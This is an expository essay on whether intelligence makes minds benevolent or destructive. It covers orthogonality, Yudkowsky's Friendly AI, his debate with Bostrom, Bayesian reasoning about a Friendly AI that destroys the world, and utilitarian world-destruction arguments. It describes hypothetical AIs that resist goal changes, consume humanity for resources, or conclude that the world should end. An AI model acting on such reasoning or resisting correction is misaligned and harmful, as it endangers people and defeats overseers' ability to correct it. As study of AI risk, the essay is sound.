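# Whether greater intelligence makes a mind benevolent, malevolent or destructive

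## Intelligence, goals, benevolence and malevolence

Moral philosophers have long asked whether greater intelligence makes a mind benevolent, malevolent or destructive, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question again. Plato gave one of the earliest answers in his *Republic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the philosopher J. L. Mackie read Plato as saying that philosophers who come to know the Good are fit to rule with unchecked power, because that knowledge alone moves them to pursue it. Several writers on AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold something close to the opposite view, that a mind could be extremely clever and want almost anything. Some add that a clever enough mind would be dangerous almost regardless of what it wanted.

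Suppose engineers build an AI to be benevolent and it destroys the world. Perhaps they made a mistake with this one machine, or perhaps any sufficiently intelligent being would do the same. Deciding which is true requires distinguishing between how intelligent a mind is, what it wants and what it causes, which people tend to conflate in ordinary speech.

### Two senses of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is working out how to get what one wants. A traveller who finds the only combination of trains that reaches a wedding on time shows intelligence in this sense, and so does a burglar who works out when a house will be empty. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote two similar definitions from computer scientists who work on AI. Shane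 Legg and Marcus Hutter, drawing on more than 70 earlier definitions, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Stuart Russell calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. None of these definitions restricts what the goals can be.

People also ask whether their goals are worth having, which most of us would call intelligent. The burglar may wonder whether he wants to live by theft. Reflective intelligence includes this ability to judge one's own goals. Müller and Cannon call it general intelligence, and they point out that humans do sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act on the new one. Even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to find it pointless. Müller and Cannon also argue that the standard argument that AI threatens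 human survival switches between the two senses of intelligence, a charge that *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) rejects.

An example that Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference between skill at planning and reflective intelligence. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner. He could, for instance, schedule all his painful dental work for Tuesdays and find low prices for it. If he lacks anything, it is reflective intelligence. Here, "intelligence" without the adjective means only skill at planning.

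### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Yudkowsky (2001) calls these "supergoals" and "subgoals" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to design a benevolent machine, and illustrates the difference with the trip to work. A commuter opens the car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job to make money. These are all instrumental goals, and for most people so is making money. If a mother spends the money on her child's happiness, and wants that happiness for no further reason, then her child's happiness is a final goal.

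Instrumental goals get all of their value from the goals they serve, as a numerical example from Yudkowsky shows. Suppose a mind rates taking some action A at 23.75 and not taking it at 8.94. A is then worth the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the mind's rating of A then drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35, although E itself hasn't changed. Similarly, when a commuter loses the car keys, getting into the car is no longer worth anything and catching the train becomes the new instrumental goal, but the final goal stays the same.

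An agent's actions also depend on its beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, so it sets the sponge on fire. An onlooker would guess that it wanted to burn the sponge.

Whether a goal is final or instrumental can matter a good deal. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the same theory, gives the example of an AI in a car factory that paints cars green. If green paint is only a means to giving customers the cars they want, the AI will switch to red when the factory asks. If painting cars green is its final goal, it will resist the change, because it can predict that a future self with a different goal would leave cars the wrong colour.

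Humans fit this scheme only roughly. Yudkowsky concedes that no single level of a person's mind clearly holds the final goals, since one could look for these in the person's professed philosophy, emotions, or pleasure and pain. So a claim about what somebody "ultimately" wants is often a disputable interpretation.

### Benevolence, malevolence, indifference and destructiveness

A benevolent mind has the good of others as a final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A malevolent mind has harm to others as a final goal, and an indifferent mind has neither. By these definitions, a contract killer who harms people for the fee, and would leave them alone for the same money, is indifferent to his victims. Most people would still call him evil, and classing him as indifferent does not excuse him. But it lets us predict what would stop him, which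 a broader use of "malevolent" would not.

Destructiveness is a different kind of property because it concerns effects. Something is destructive to the extent that it ruins or kills, whether or not it means to, so an earthquake can be destructive even though it has no goals.

Four cases are somewhat hard to classify under these definitions. The first is a sadist who tortures people. Suppose someone offered him a pill that gave exactly the same pleasure with no victim. If he would take it instead of torturing people, then he wanted the pleasure, and their pain was a means to it. He is malevolent in the strict sense only if he would refuse the pill because he wants the suffering itself. Even then he need not be destructive, since he could be locked in a cell and harm nobody for the rest of his life.

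A builder who paves over an anthill to make a driveway has nothing against ants, but the result is as bad for the colony as if he hated them. He may be building the driveway for a family he loves, which would make him benevolent towards his family and indifferent to ants. "Benevolent" and "indifferent" therefore only make sense when we specify towards whom. Yudkowsky mentions a scenario, popular with sceptics, that puts humans in the position of the ants. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing equipment to solve it, exterminating humanity in the process.

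Yudkowsky gives the example of a doctor who administers a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient, who has explicitly asked to die and given informed consent. He offers the case as a reason to doubt that killing a human is always unfriendly behaviour. If the doctor acts for the patient's sake, he is benevolent. People may still disagree about whether he has done harm, because some think death is always a loss to the person who dies and others think it can be a release. Calling a mind benevolent therefore means that it aims at the good of others, but leaves open what that good is and whether the mind has judged it correctly.

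The last example is a ruler who wants his people to eat. He fixes the price of grain low enough for the poor to afford. Farmers lose money on every field and stop sowing, and the next year there is a famine. This ruler is benevolent and very destructive. His final goal was fine, but he badly mispredicted the effects of his policy, much as with the sponge. He is the only one of the four whose victims would clearly have gained if he had been more intelligent.

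### Superintelligence, uploads and Friendly AI

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Exceeding them in one task is not enough. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. They describe two ways in which a superintelligence might come about. One is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which an AI intelligent enough to understand its own design builds a better version, which then builds a better one again. The other is to speed up thought. A human mind running a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a millennium in about eight and a half hours. It would still think as humans do, whereas a redesigned mind might have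 ideas that no human could have in any amount of time.

An upload is a human mind copied into a computer and run there. Nobody has made one. In the procedure Bostrom and Yudkowsky sketch, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to capture every neuron and its connections, perhaps by slicing it thinly, which would destroy it. They would combine the resulting map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, then run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this worked, the program would have the essential functions of the original brain. Bostrom notes that an upload, unlike an AI built from scratch, might inherit the motives of the person scanned, and might keep some of them even after upgrades had made it superintelligent. He also warns that the copying or the upgrading could corrupt an upload's values, so even an upload of a kind person might not be benevolent.

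Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. In the FAQ of *Creating Friendly AI*, in answer to the question of whether all morality is relative, he defines Friendliness as "the set of actions, behaviors, and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent". He says a Friendly AI does what a person asks as long as nobody else gets hurt, and causes no involuntary pain, death, alteration or violation of personal space. An unfriendly AI "starts killing people". Yudkowsky grants that these words may have no single best interpretation, but argues that designers have at least one definite target as long as 95% of the world's population would consider it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species.

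This definition covers conduct and results but not motives. Yudkowsky left motives out deliberately, to avoid committing the field to one internal design, although he thought a successful design would be a machine that wants to be Friendly. An AI can therefore have either Friendliness or benevolence without the other. One that cared nothing for people would count as Friendly if its actions happened to do them only good, while a well-meaning AI that repeated the ruler's mistake would not. Friendliness also concerns only humans, so a machine could destroy any number of anthills and remain Friendly. *What is Friendly AI?* states the standard more loosely, requiring actions that are beneficial "on the whole", which seems to allow some harm along the way.

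Yudkowsky's glossary uses "a Friendly AI" to mean either an AI that somebody designed to be Friendly or an AI that is Friendly at the moment. A machine designed to be Friendly could therefore destroy the world, though by definition it would not be Friendly while doing so. When an otherwise Friendly AI mistakenly acts in an unfriendly way, Yudkowsky calls this a "failure of Friendliness". He lists an error in the machine's final goals and a false belief about the world as likely causes.

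### Moral realism and moral internalism

Arguments that intelligence improves a mind's goals often rest partly on moral realism, the view that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this view as the common ground among realists. Some versions add that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. This stronger view is the relevant one for minds that may be nothing like ours.

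Bromwich (2013) describes moral internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something will necessarily have some motivation to do it. Externalists accept that judgment and motivation usually go together. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, gives the example of a person who thinks eating meat is wrong and avoids it. But externalists hold that someone could sincerely make such a judgment and have no motivation to act on it.

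### Three separate questions

"Does intelligence make minds good or bad?" bundles together at least three questions, and they call for different evidence.

Intelligence can coexist with bad goals, at least in humans. This claim is only about what is possible, so one brilliant sadist is enough to prove it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which extends the claim to minds far more intelligent than humans.

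A brilliant sadist shows that high intelligence and bad goals can occur together, but is very little evidence about whether intelligence makes bad goals more or less likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The likelihood of bad goals also depends on which minds are being considered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it a mistake to ask whether AIs will be good or evil, as though AIs were a single species, and suggest answering "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" Humans all share one basic brain architecture, so even a firm link between intelligence and kindness among people might not hold for machines.

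To test whether intelligence makes the effects of a mind's goals worse, one has to hold the goals fixed and vary only the skill. The four cases then give different results. A cleverer sadist finds more victims and a cleverer builder clears more ground, but a cleverer ruler foresees the famine and drops the policy, and the doctor's case hardly changes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that humans, through their intelligence, have carved up mountains, farmed deserts and unintentionally changed the climate, and that a more powerful intelligence could have even larger consequences. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources, is also relevant. It is consistent to believe that intelligence makes most minds kinder and that it makes the unkind ones much more dangerous.

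## The argument from one Friendly AI to every intelligent being

If an AI built to be benevolent destroyed the world, some people might conclude that any sufficiently intelligent being would do the same. This conclusion is more tempting to people who believe that some actions are objectively right, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover which ones and therefore do them. If one superintelligence destroyed the world, they would expect every other superintelligence to do so too. Yudkowsky held a similar view in the late 1990s but later gave it up.

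### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 1998

In December 1998, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about how fast to push for the Singularity, the creation of minds far more intelligent than ours. They were writing on the Extropians list, an email list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Bostrom thought the answer might depend on who would survive the Singularity. He said that if waiting a year would greatly improve everyone's chances, waiting was probably right.

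Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied that nobody needed to plan for this. He argued that the reasoning for saving the people now alive would bind superintelligences too, unless it was wrong. He admitted that morality might not bind superintelligences at all, in which case "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way to find out except by trying.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know what morality requires. Bostrom pointed out that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Yudkowsky would say only that such torture was at least 90% likely to be not right, though he said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. A month later, in *Re: Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that if he knew the objective morality, he would not be building superintelligences to tell him what it was. Someone who treats a machine as the best available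 authority on right and wrong will find it hard to dismiss an unwelcome verdict as a malfunction.

Bostrom answered, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral" (quoted in Yudkowsky 1998, 6 December). He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but not that it would necessarily be motivated to act on that knowledge, so he wanted designers to build in strong moral drives.

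Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that any fixed set of values might contain a mistake or conflict with what the AI later found to be true. He imagined an AI with a rigid definition of "human" that kept people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He concluded that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of values. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure that a superintelligence would be kind to humans.

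The next day Bostrom (1998) described his alternative. Designers would define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the superintelligence a strong desire to follow it. They would not have to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply. They could also add safeguards, such as a clause that let people overrule the other rules by democratic decision. Bostrom conceded that a mistake might still be fatal. But he thought favouring human survival was worthwhile even if it was slightly immoral. One reason was that people want to survive. The other was insurance, in case human life did have great moral value and a selfish superintelligence destroyed it.

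Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have drawn different lessons from a catastrophe. If an AI designed to seek correct moral answers, as Yudkowsky then wanted, had wiped out humanity, he would have had to take seriously the possibility that this was the correct answer. Bostrom could have said that the machine knew it was doing wrong and didn't care, and that a machine with better motives might have behaved differently.

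### Yudkowsky's early argument and his change of mind

Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed the reasoning behind his early view, which he dates to 1997. It used expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let B and N be the values of building and not building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, the young Yudkowsky assumed, every outcome has a value of zero. The advantage of building is then

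p × (B − N) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever p is, so we can always act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to agree on what that meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that this would be right or that nothing is right, in which case there can be nothing wrong with building one.

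That last step is close to generalising from one Friendly AI to every intelligent being. By this reasoning, if a superintelligence did wipe out humanity, we would have to conclude either that this was right, and that other superintelligences would presumably do it too, or that nothing was right. This leaves out the possibility that the machine was badly made.

Yudkowsky now thinks the argument has too many flaws to count. One is that the second term would also vanish if every outcome were worth 100, so the zero does not come from meaninglessness. A more serious flaw is that he had pictured "should" as a pure force that would move any mind that worked it out. He therefore assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels every possible mind is also what people mean by "right". But people who call torture wrong are not usually predicting how every possible mind would behave.

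He also came to doubt that anything compels every possible mind. *Creating Friendly AI* treats the idea as a hope, but his later essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* rejects it. Minds are physical systems, so if one responds to an argument by doing X, it should be possible to specify another that responds by doing Y. For example, if a transistor in one mind puts out three volts when the mind accepts an argument, one could design a nearly identical mind with a small extra mechanism that changes the output. This is a strong objection to a claim about every possible being, but a weaker one to a claim about the minds that anyone is likely to build, since few engineers would want the extra mechanism.

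In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls that his doubts began in 2000, when he thought that Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, would probably prefer not to die even if life was meaningless. By his old argument, if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect Atkins's wishes either. But people with such wishes would have a reason to support a rival project that did respect them. Yudkowsky therefore started to work out a "fallback morality" for an AI to use if pure logic gave it no motives.

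His messages from that September show him partway between the two views. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that the AI will discard its programmers' initial suggestions if an objective morality exists, but has no reason to if none exists. The next day, Yudkowsky (2000) described the danger as a mind that sees no particular difference between humans and other matter and uses us for spare parts. If an AI did have the goal of being friendly to humans, it would be because its programmers had put it there.

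Readers of the list had trouble following the argument. One of them, xgl (2000), understood that the kind of mind Yudkowsky envisioned would act only because the action was objectively right, and proposed to approach it with "fear and trembling". Three days later, xgl added that it might also act because it had nothing better to do.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat that let him slowly reconsider his views about morality. By 2016 he had reversed them. The economist Bryan Caplan had disagreed with him about the risk from AI, and Caplan (2016) reproduces a list of claims that Yudkowsky challenged him to deny, including that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed with the first and found the second too full of jargon to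 judge. Yudkowsky's position was now roughly the one Bostrom held in 1998. His change of mind doesn't prove the earlier view wrong, and other writers still defend moral realism as a reason to expect intelligent minds to converge.

### Crises, uploads and the standard for a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in the middle of this change. He says he would gladly accept an objective morality if he could get one, but he does not rely on it. He wants the AI to keep its values sound by judging each part against the whole, as a careful human philosopher might. Three passages nonetheless seem to give the generalisation some support.

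Yudkowsky describes what he calls a philosophical crisis, in which an AI learns something that makes it abandon a large part of what its programmers taught it. It might find that they had a deep unconscious prejudice, catch them in a deliberate lie, or discover an objective morality. The result would look to the programmers like a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, "except that the AI is right". He means that a human who reasoned as people ought to would find no errors in the AI's thinking.

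Yudkowsky then adds that the AI "may even be correct". Reasoning can pass inspection without being correct, since mathematicians have often accepted proofs that turned out to contain mistakes. If the AI is correct, a human intelligent enough to follow its thinking would start to have a similar crisis. One mind's crisis can therefore spread to others, though Yudkowsky mentions only humans here. He also warns that if the AI is no more intelligent than people, the likely explanation is an ordinary failure of Friendliness.

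Yudkowsky also sets a standard that the AI must meet before it is built. Its solution must be at least as good as any that a living human would develop, or any that an uploaded human would develop after improving itself to superintelligence. The AI should also be less likely to go wrong than the upload, which might start with a bad character or damage itself while upgrading. In an emergency, an AI that falls short may be acceptable if the added risk is small compared with the risk that humanity will destroy itself in some other way while it waits, for example with military nanotechnology.

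In the FAQ, Yudkowsky also considers whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence instead of an AI. He answers that in an ideal world the AI would be so obviously more trustworthy that even people with a working uploading device in front of them would send the AI first. They could check this with what he calls wisdom tournaments, in which the programmers test whether a version of the AI still decides correctly with half its mind shut down, false information, deliberate bugs and added biases. He says an AI that easily passed moral tests that would have broken Gandhi would be very Friendly.

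Near the end of the book, Yudkowsky sets designers a further goal, which is that their AI should be able to bring about a happier future if any mind could. If engineers met this goal and their AI destroyed the world because no happier future was possible, then nobody else could bring one about either. But the disaster would be a good reason to suspect that the engineers had missed the goal.

Even an AI that met the standard would be limited evidence about other minds. If the best possible mind concludes that the world should end, a worse mind may disagree. A selfish upload who enjoyed living in the world, for example, would have good reason to preserve it. So the comparison with uploads extends the conclusion, at most, to uploads who are as good as the AI.

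### The argument step by step

None of the writers above stated the generalisation in the following form, but these are roughly the steps it needs.

1. Engineers build an AI to be Friendly.
2. In its values and judgement, the AI is at least as good as any human or self-improved upload.
3. The AI destroys the world.
4. It does so because it has reasoned correctly, and not because of a defect or a false belief.
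5. Any sufficiently intelligent being would reach the same conclusion.
6. Any being that reaches this conclusion acts on it.
7. Therefore, any sufficiently intelligent being destroys the world.

The conclusion follows from steps 5 and 6 alone. The story about the AI in steps 1 to 4 is only evidence for those two steps, so the argument depends on how good that evidence is.

Part of the argument undermines the rest. Before the disaster, the engineers might have had excellent reasons to think their AI was as good as any upload. Afterwards, they would have to weigh those reasons against the fact that it had destroyed the world, which a badly made AI might also do. So they cannot simply hold on to step 2 and use it to prove step 4.

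Step 5, that every intelligent being would reach the same conclusion, fails if the AI's reasoning started from its values. Suppose it reasoned that suffering is terrible, that ending the world is the only way to stop suffering, and that the world should therefore end. A mind that did not care about suffering could agree that each inference was valid and still have no reason to act on the conclusion. Similarly, a chess player who wants to lose to his daughter can see which move would win without wanting to play it.

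Step 6 requires the moral motive to outweigh every other motive, every time, in every being. Moral internalism guarantees only some motivation to act on a moral judgment. A person can have some motivation to get up at six and still stay in bed. Similarly, a superintelligence might sincerely judge that the world ought to end and still want to go on living in it.

### What "a Friendly AI destroys the world" can mean

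The story also depends on what "Friendly" means. Yudkowsky defines it by behaviour, and under his definition "a Friendly AI destroys the world" is almost a contradiction. It isn't quite one because he allows for extenuating circumstances, as with the doctor and the dying patient. Perhaps an AI could end the world without being unfriendly if every person on Earth had asked it to and fully understood the request.

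The phrase makes sense if "a Friendly AI" means one built to be Friendly. Some bridges that were built to be safe collapse. We might call one of them "a safe bridge that collapsed", but we wouldn't infer that safety requires bridges to collapse, or that all bridges will.

It also makes sense if it means an AI that destroys the world because that is the right thing to do. This is the case that resembles a philosophical crisis. A story about a machine cannot settle whether a benevolent mind could ever be right to destroy the world, because that is a question in moral philosophy.

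The generalisation is persuasive largely because it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing. Most people will accept that an AI built to be Friendly might destroy the world, since engineers make mistakes. But step 4 requires an AI that acted rightly, which is much harder to accept, and accepting the first claim does not commit anyone to the second.

The designers' horror would not prove that the AI had malfunctioned. Yudkowsky wants a truly perfect Friendly AI to do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers are wrong about what that is. But he adds that its philosophy should still match the intuitive aspects of friendliness, such as not killing off humans, so a disaster would be strong evidence of a malfunction.

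### Three possible causes

How much we can infer about other minds from one machine's behaviour depends on what caused that behaviour. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses a similar problem, in which an AI catches its programmers in a mistake and has to decide what else they may have got wrong. Yudkowsky answers that one mistake predicts another only to the extent that the two have a common cause. If the programmers made an honest slip on one question, the AI can still trust the methods they taught it for detecting errors, provided they thought about the question and the methods more or less independently. But if they lied deliberately, the AI should expect that they also lied about how to detect lies.

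The AI might have destroyed the world because of a defect in how it was built. Perhaps the engineers gave it a slightly wrong final goal, or it had a false belief about what its actions would do. In that case we should worry about other machines with the same design, training or builders, but not about an unrelated AI, and still less about an upload.

Building a benevolent AI may be so difficult that every team gets it wrong, in which case nearly every powerful AI that people built would be dangerous. This claim is much more plausible than the generalisation to every intelligent being, and would be almost as alarming. But it concerns the limits of human engineers, so it would not apply to minds that came about in some other way.

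Alternatively, the AI may have reasoned correctly from good values. Then the danger extends to beings who share those values, know the same relevant facts, can follow the reasoning and are moved enough by it to act. These could include some humans. They would not include a sadist who wanted his victims to stay alive, however intelligent he was, and they might not include a being with the same values in a different situation, such as one on a planet where nobody suffered.

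Finally, intelligence itself may have been the cause, in which case any mind would become destructive once it was intelligent enough. Only this explanation would support a conclusion about every intelligent being. It might happen through the pursuit of power and resources, which many writers expect from agents with very different goals, or through an insight that motivates every mind regardless of what it wanted before.

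In his book, Yudkowsky describes a benign version of such an insight, a chain of reasoning that would make a completely passive intelligence, one with no preferences at all, want to be Friendly. He compares it to a meaning of life that one could explain to a rock. If the generalisation relies on an insight, it requires an equally powerful argument with the opposite result.

### How much one disaster should change our minds

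A calculation with invented figures can show how these explanations compete. Suppose astronomers on another planet watch a supposedly Friendly superintelligence destroy Earth. Beforehand, they gave a 1% probability to the universal claim that any sufficiently intelligent being destroys the world. The disaster was certain if that claim is true. Otherwise, assume for now that only a defect could have caused it.

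Suppose the chance of such a defect was 10%. Out of 10,000 imaginary cases, the universal claim is true in 100, and the world ends in all of them. It is false in the other 9,900, and the world ends in 990 of those. So the claim is true in 100 of the 1,090 cases where the world ends. This should raise the astronomers' confidence in the claim from 1% to about 9%, but they should still think a defect far more likely.

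If the engineers were much better and the chance of a fatal defect was 0.1%, the world would end in about 10 of the 9,900 cases where the claim is false. The probability of the universal claim would then rise to 100 out of 110, or about 91%. The two explanations are equally likely when the chance of a defect is about 1%.

The more trustworthy the AI seemed beforehand, the more its failure supports the universal claim. If an AI had passed every wisdom tournament and still destroyed the world, human error would be a less satisfying explanation than usual. This is the best argument for the universal claim, and it is why Yudkowsky's very high standard for a Friendly AI matters so much.

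But the astronomers also have to consider whether the 0.1% figure is reliable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the engineers' safety tests were worthless, in which case an AI has a 50% chance of a fatal defect. The overall chance of a defect is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%, and the probability of the universal claim drops from 91% to 28%. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI's trust in its programmers. If the AI thinks there is at least a 0.2% chance that they overstate their confidence in everything, nothing they say can make it more than 99.8% sure, unless it finds another reason to trust them.

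The calculation has so far left out the possibility that the AI reasoned correctly from good values. We can include this by adding a values claim, that any sufficiently intelligent being with this AI's values destroys the world but beings with other values need not. Like the universal claim, this claim makes the disaster certain if it is true. The table shows what the astronomers should believe after the disaster, for different starting probabilities of the values claim. The universal claim always starts at 1%, and some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

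| Values claim beforehand | Chance of a fatal defect | Universal claim afterwards | Values claim afterwards | Defect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 4% | 10% | 7% | 28% | 66% |
| 4% | 0.1% | 20% | 79% | 2% |

If the engineers are excellent and the values claim starts at 4%, the universal claim ends up at 20% instead of 91%. Starting the values claim higher seems reasonable, because it requires only that certain values lead to destruction, while the universal claim requires that all values do.

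The disaster gives the astronomers no reason to favour one claim over the other, because it was certain to happen if either was true. If the values claim was four times as likely as the other before the disaster, it still is. Seeing more AIs with the same values destroy more planets would help to rule out a defect, but would not change this ratio.

They would need to watch a superintelligence with different values. If it left its planet alone, the universal claim would be false, but the values claim could still be true. If it destroyed its planet, the result would depend on how likely that was if the universal claim were false. Suppose both claims stand at 48%, as in one row of the table, and unrelated engineers built the second machine. If the machine had only a 0.1% chance of destroying its planet without the universal claim being true, the universal claim rises to 99.9%. But a machine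 that nobody designed to be Friendly might well have had a 50% chance of doing so anyway, perhaps to get the raw materials. Then the universal claim rises only to about 65%.

### What counts as "sufficiently" intelligent

The argument assumes that we can tell which minds the universal claim covers. But "Any sufficiently intelligent being destroys the world" leaves "sufficiently" undefined. Billions of humans have lived without destroying the world, and a defender can reply that none of them was intelligent enough. If engineers then built a harmless AI more intelligent than any human, the defender could say the same about the AI. No number of harmless minds could then refute the claim, but only because we could no longer use it to predict how any of them would behave.

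At worst, "sufficiently intelligent" means "intelligent enough to see that the world should be destroyed, and to destroy it". The claim is then true by definition and gives us no reason to fear any particular mind.

To avoid this, a defender has to set the threshold in advance, without mentioning destruction. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom, offers a threshold that might work. It defines a superintelligence as one that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do some things no individual could but do not meet this standard in nearly every field. With this threshold, a single harmless superintelligence would refute the universal claim, but harmless humans would not, since no human qualifies. If the threshold were set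 at the level of a clever human, harmless clever humans would already refute the claim.

Even Bostrom's definition leaves some room for evasion, because it includes general wisdom. Someone could insist that a wise being would see that the world ought to end, so any being that spared it must have lacked wisdom. To keep the test fair, we would have to measure wisdom independently of the being's verdict about the world, for instance by how well it advised people on problems where we could check the results.

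A vague threshold should also reduce how much a disaster supports the claim. In the calculation above, the universal claim gained so much because it made the disaster certain. If there was only an even chance that the AI was above the threshold, the claim made the disaster only about 50% likely. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal defect, the claim's probability then rises to 83% instead of 91%. A defender who counts every destructive mind as sufficiently intelligent, and every harmless one as not intelligent enough, is treating disasters as successful predictions without risking any failed ones.

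People who hold the opposite view can make the same mistake. In 1998 Bostrom remarked that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he meant this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence implies morality. Someone who believes that any sufficiently intelligent being is benevolent can always answer that those humans were not intelligent enough. Unless he says how much intelligence is enough, no example of a wicked person could prove him wrong.

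## Could a benevolent mind rightly conclude that the world should end?

An AI with no defect and no false beliefs, which cared about everyone in the world, could still conclude that the world should end and destroy it for that reason. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the 1950s, usually with a human ruler instead of an AI, and mostly as an objection to one moral theory.

### Smart's ruler and the painless weapon

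The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied with a thought experiment in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). A ruler controls a weapon that would kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. If he doesn't use it, people will have at least some toothache and illness before they die. Using it would spare them that suffering, so if reducing suffering is all that matters, he has a duty to use it. Smart thought we would call the act wicked, and took this as a reason to reject the theory.

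Popper seemed able to avoid this conclusion, because he also wanted people to resist tyranny, and killing everyone is about as tyrannical as a ruler can be. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run if everyone were dead. He called the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". This ruler has predicted the effects of his policy correctly, unlike the one who caused a famine by fixing the price of grain.

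### A world with 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering

In a hypothetical case, the world's future will contain 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering if nobody interferes. A powerful mind can leave the world alone or end it painlessly. It can also kill everyone painlessly and replace them, either with happier people or with a much larger population that has more happiness and more suffering.

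| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the world alone | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| End it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace everyone with happier people | 130 | 60 | 70 |
| Replace everyone with a larger population | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Negative utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no other available act would result in less suffering, so it favours ending the world. Traditional utilitarianism favours the outcome with the highest total in the last column. Smart preferred it because it counts the happiness in the lives that the weapon would destroy, and it does rank leaving the world alone above ending it. But if replacement is possible, traditional utilitarianism also favours killing everyone. It even favours the outcome in the bottom row, which negative utilitarianism ranks last because it has more than three times as much suffering as the present world.

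In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues more generally that traditional utilitarianism, which philosophers who use Smart's objection often prefer, faces a parallel objection at least as strong. Dale Jamieson described this objection in 1984, but according to Knutsson the academic literature has barely mentioned it since. It applies even to a paradise with no suffering. If the people there had a total well-being of 1,000 and their replacements would have 1,001, traditional utilitarianism would favour killing them all and replacing them. It can also favour killing everyone without replacing them. If the world's future held 100 units of happiness and 120 of suffering, ending it would raise the total from −20 to zero. Negative utilitarianism also has a problem with paradise, since a single brief, mild pain would be enough to justify ending an otherwise perfect world.

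Knutsson finds it less objectionable to kill in order to prevent suffering than to kill in order to create happiness. We accept that a vet may put down an injured animal, or that a police officer may shoot someone about to commit murder, but few of us would accept killing a contented man to make room for a happier one. The comparison doesn't help Smart's ruler much, though, because the vet's patient is in agony, while most people in the 100/60 world may be glad to be alive.

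Knutsson also doubts that the 100 units exist. When he examines his own experiences, he cannot find any he would call better than neutral, and he mainly felt relief at his major accomplishments. If that is true of everyone, the happiness column should contain only zeros, and both theories imply that the world should end. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently and says he is unsure how to take the argument further.

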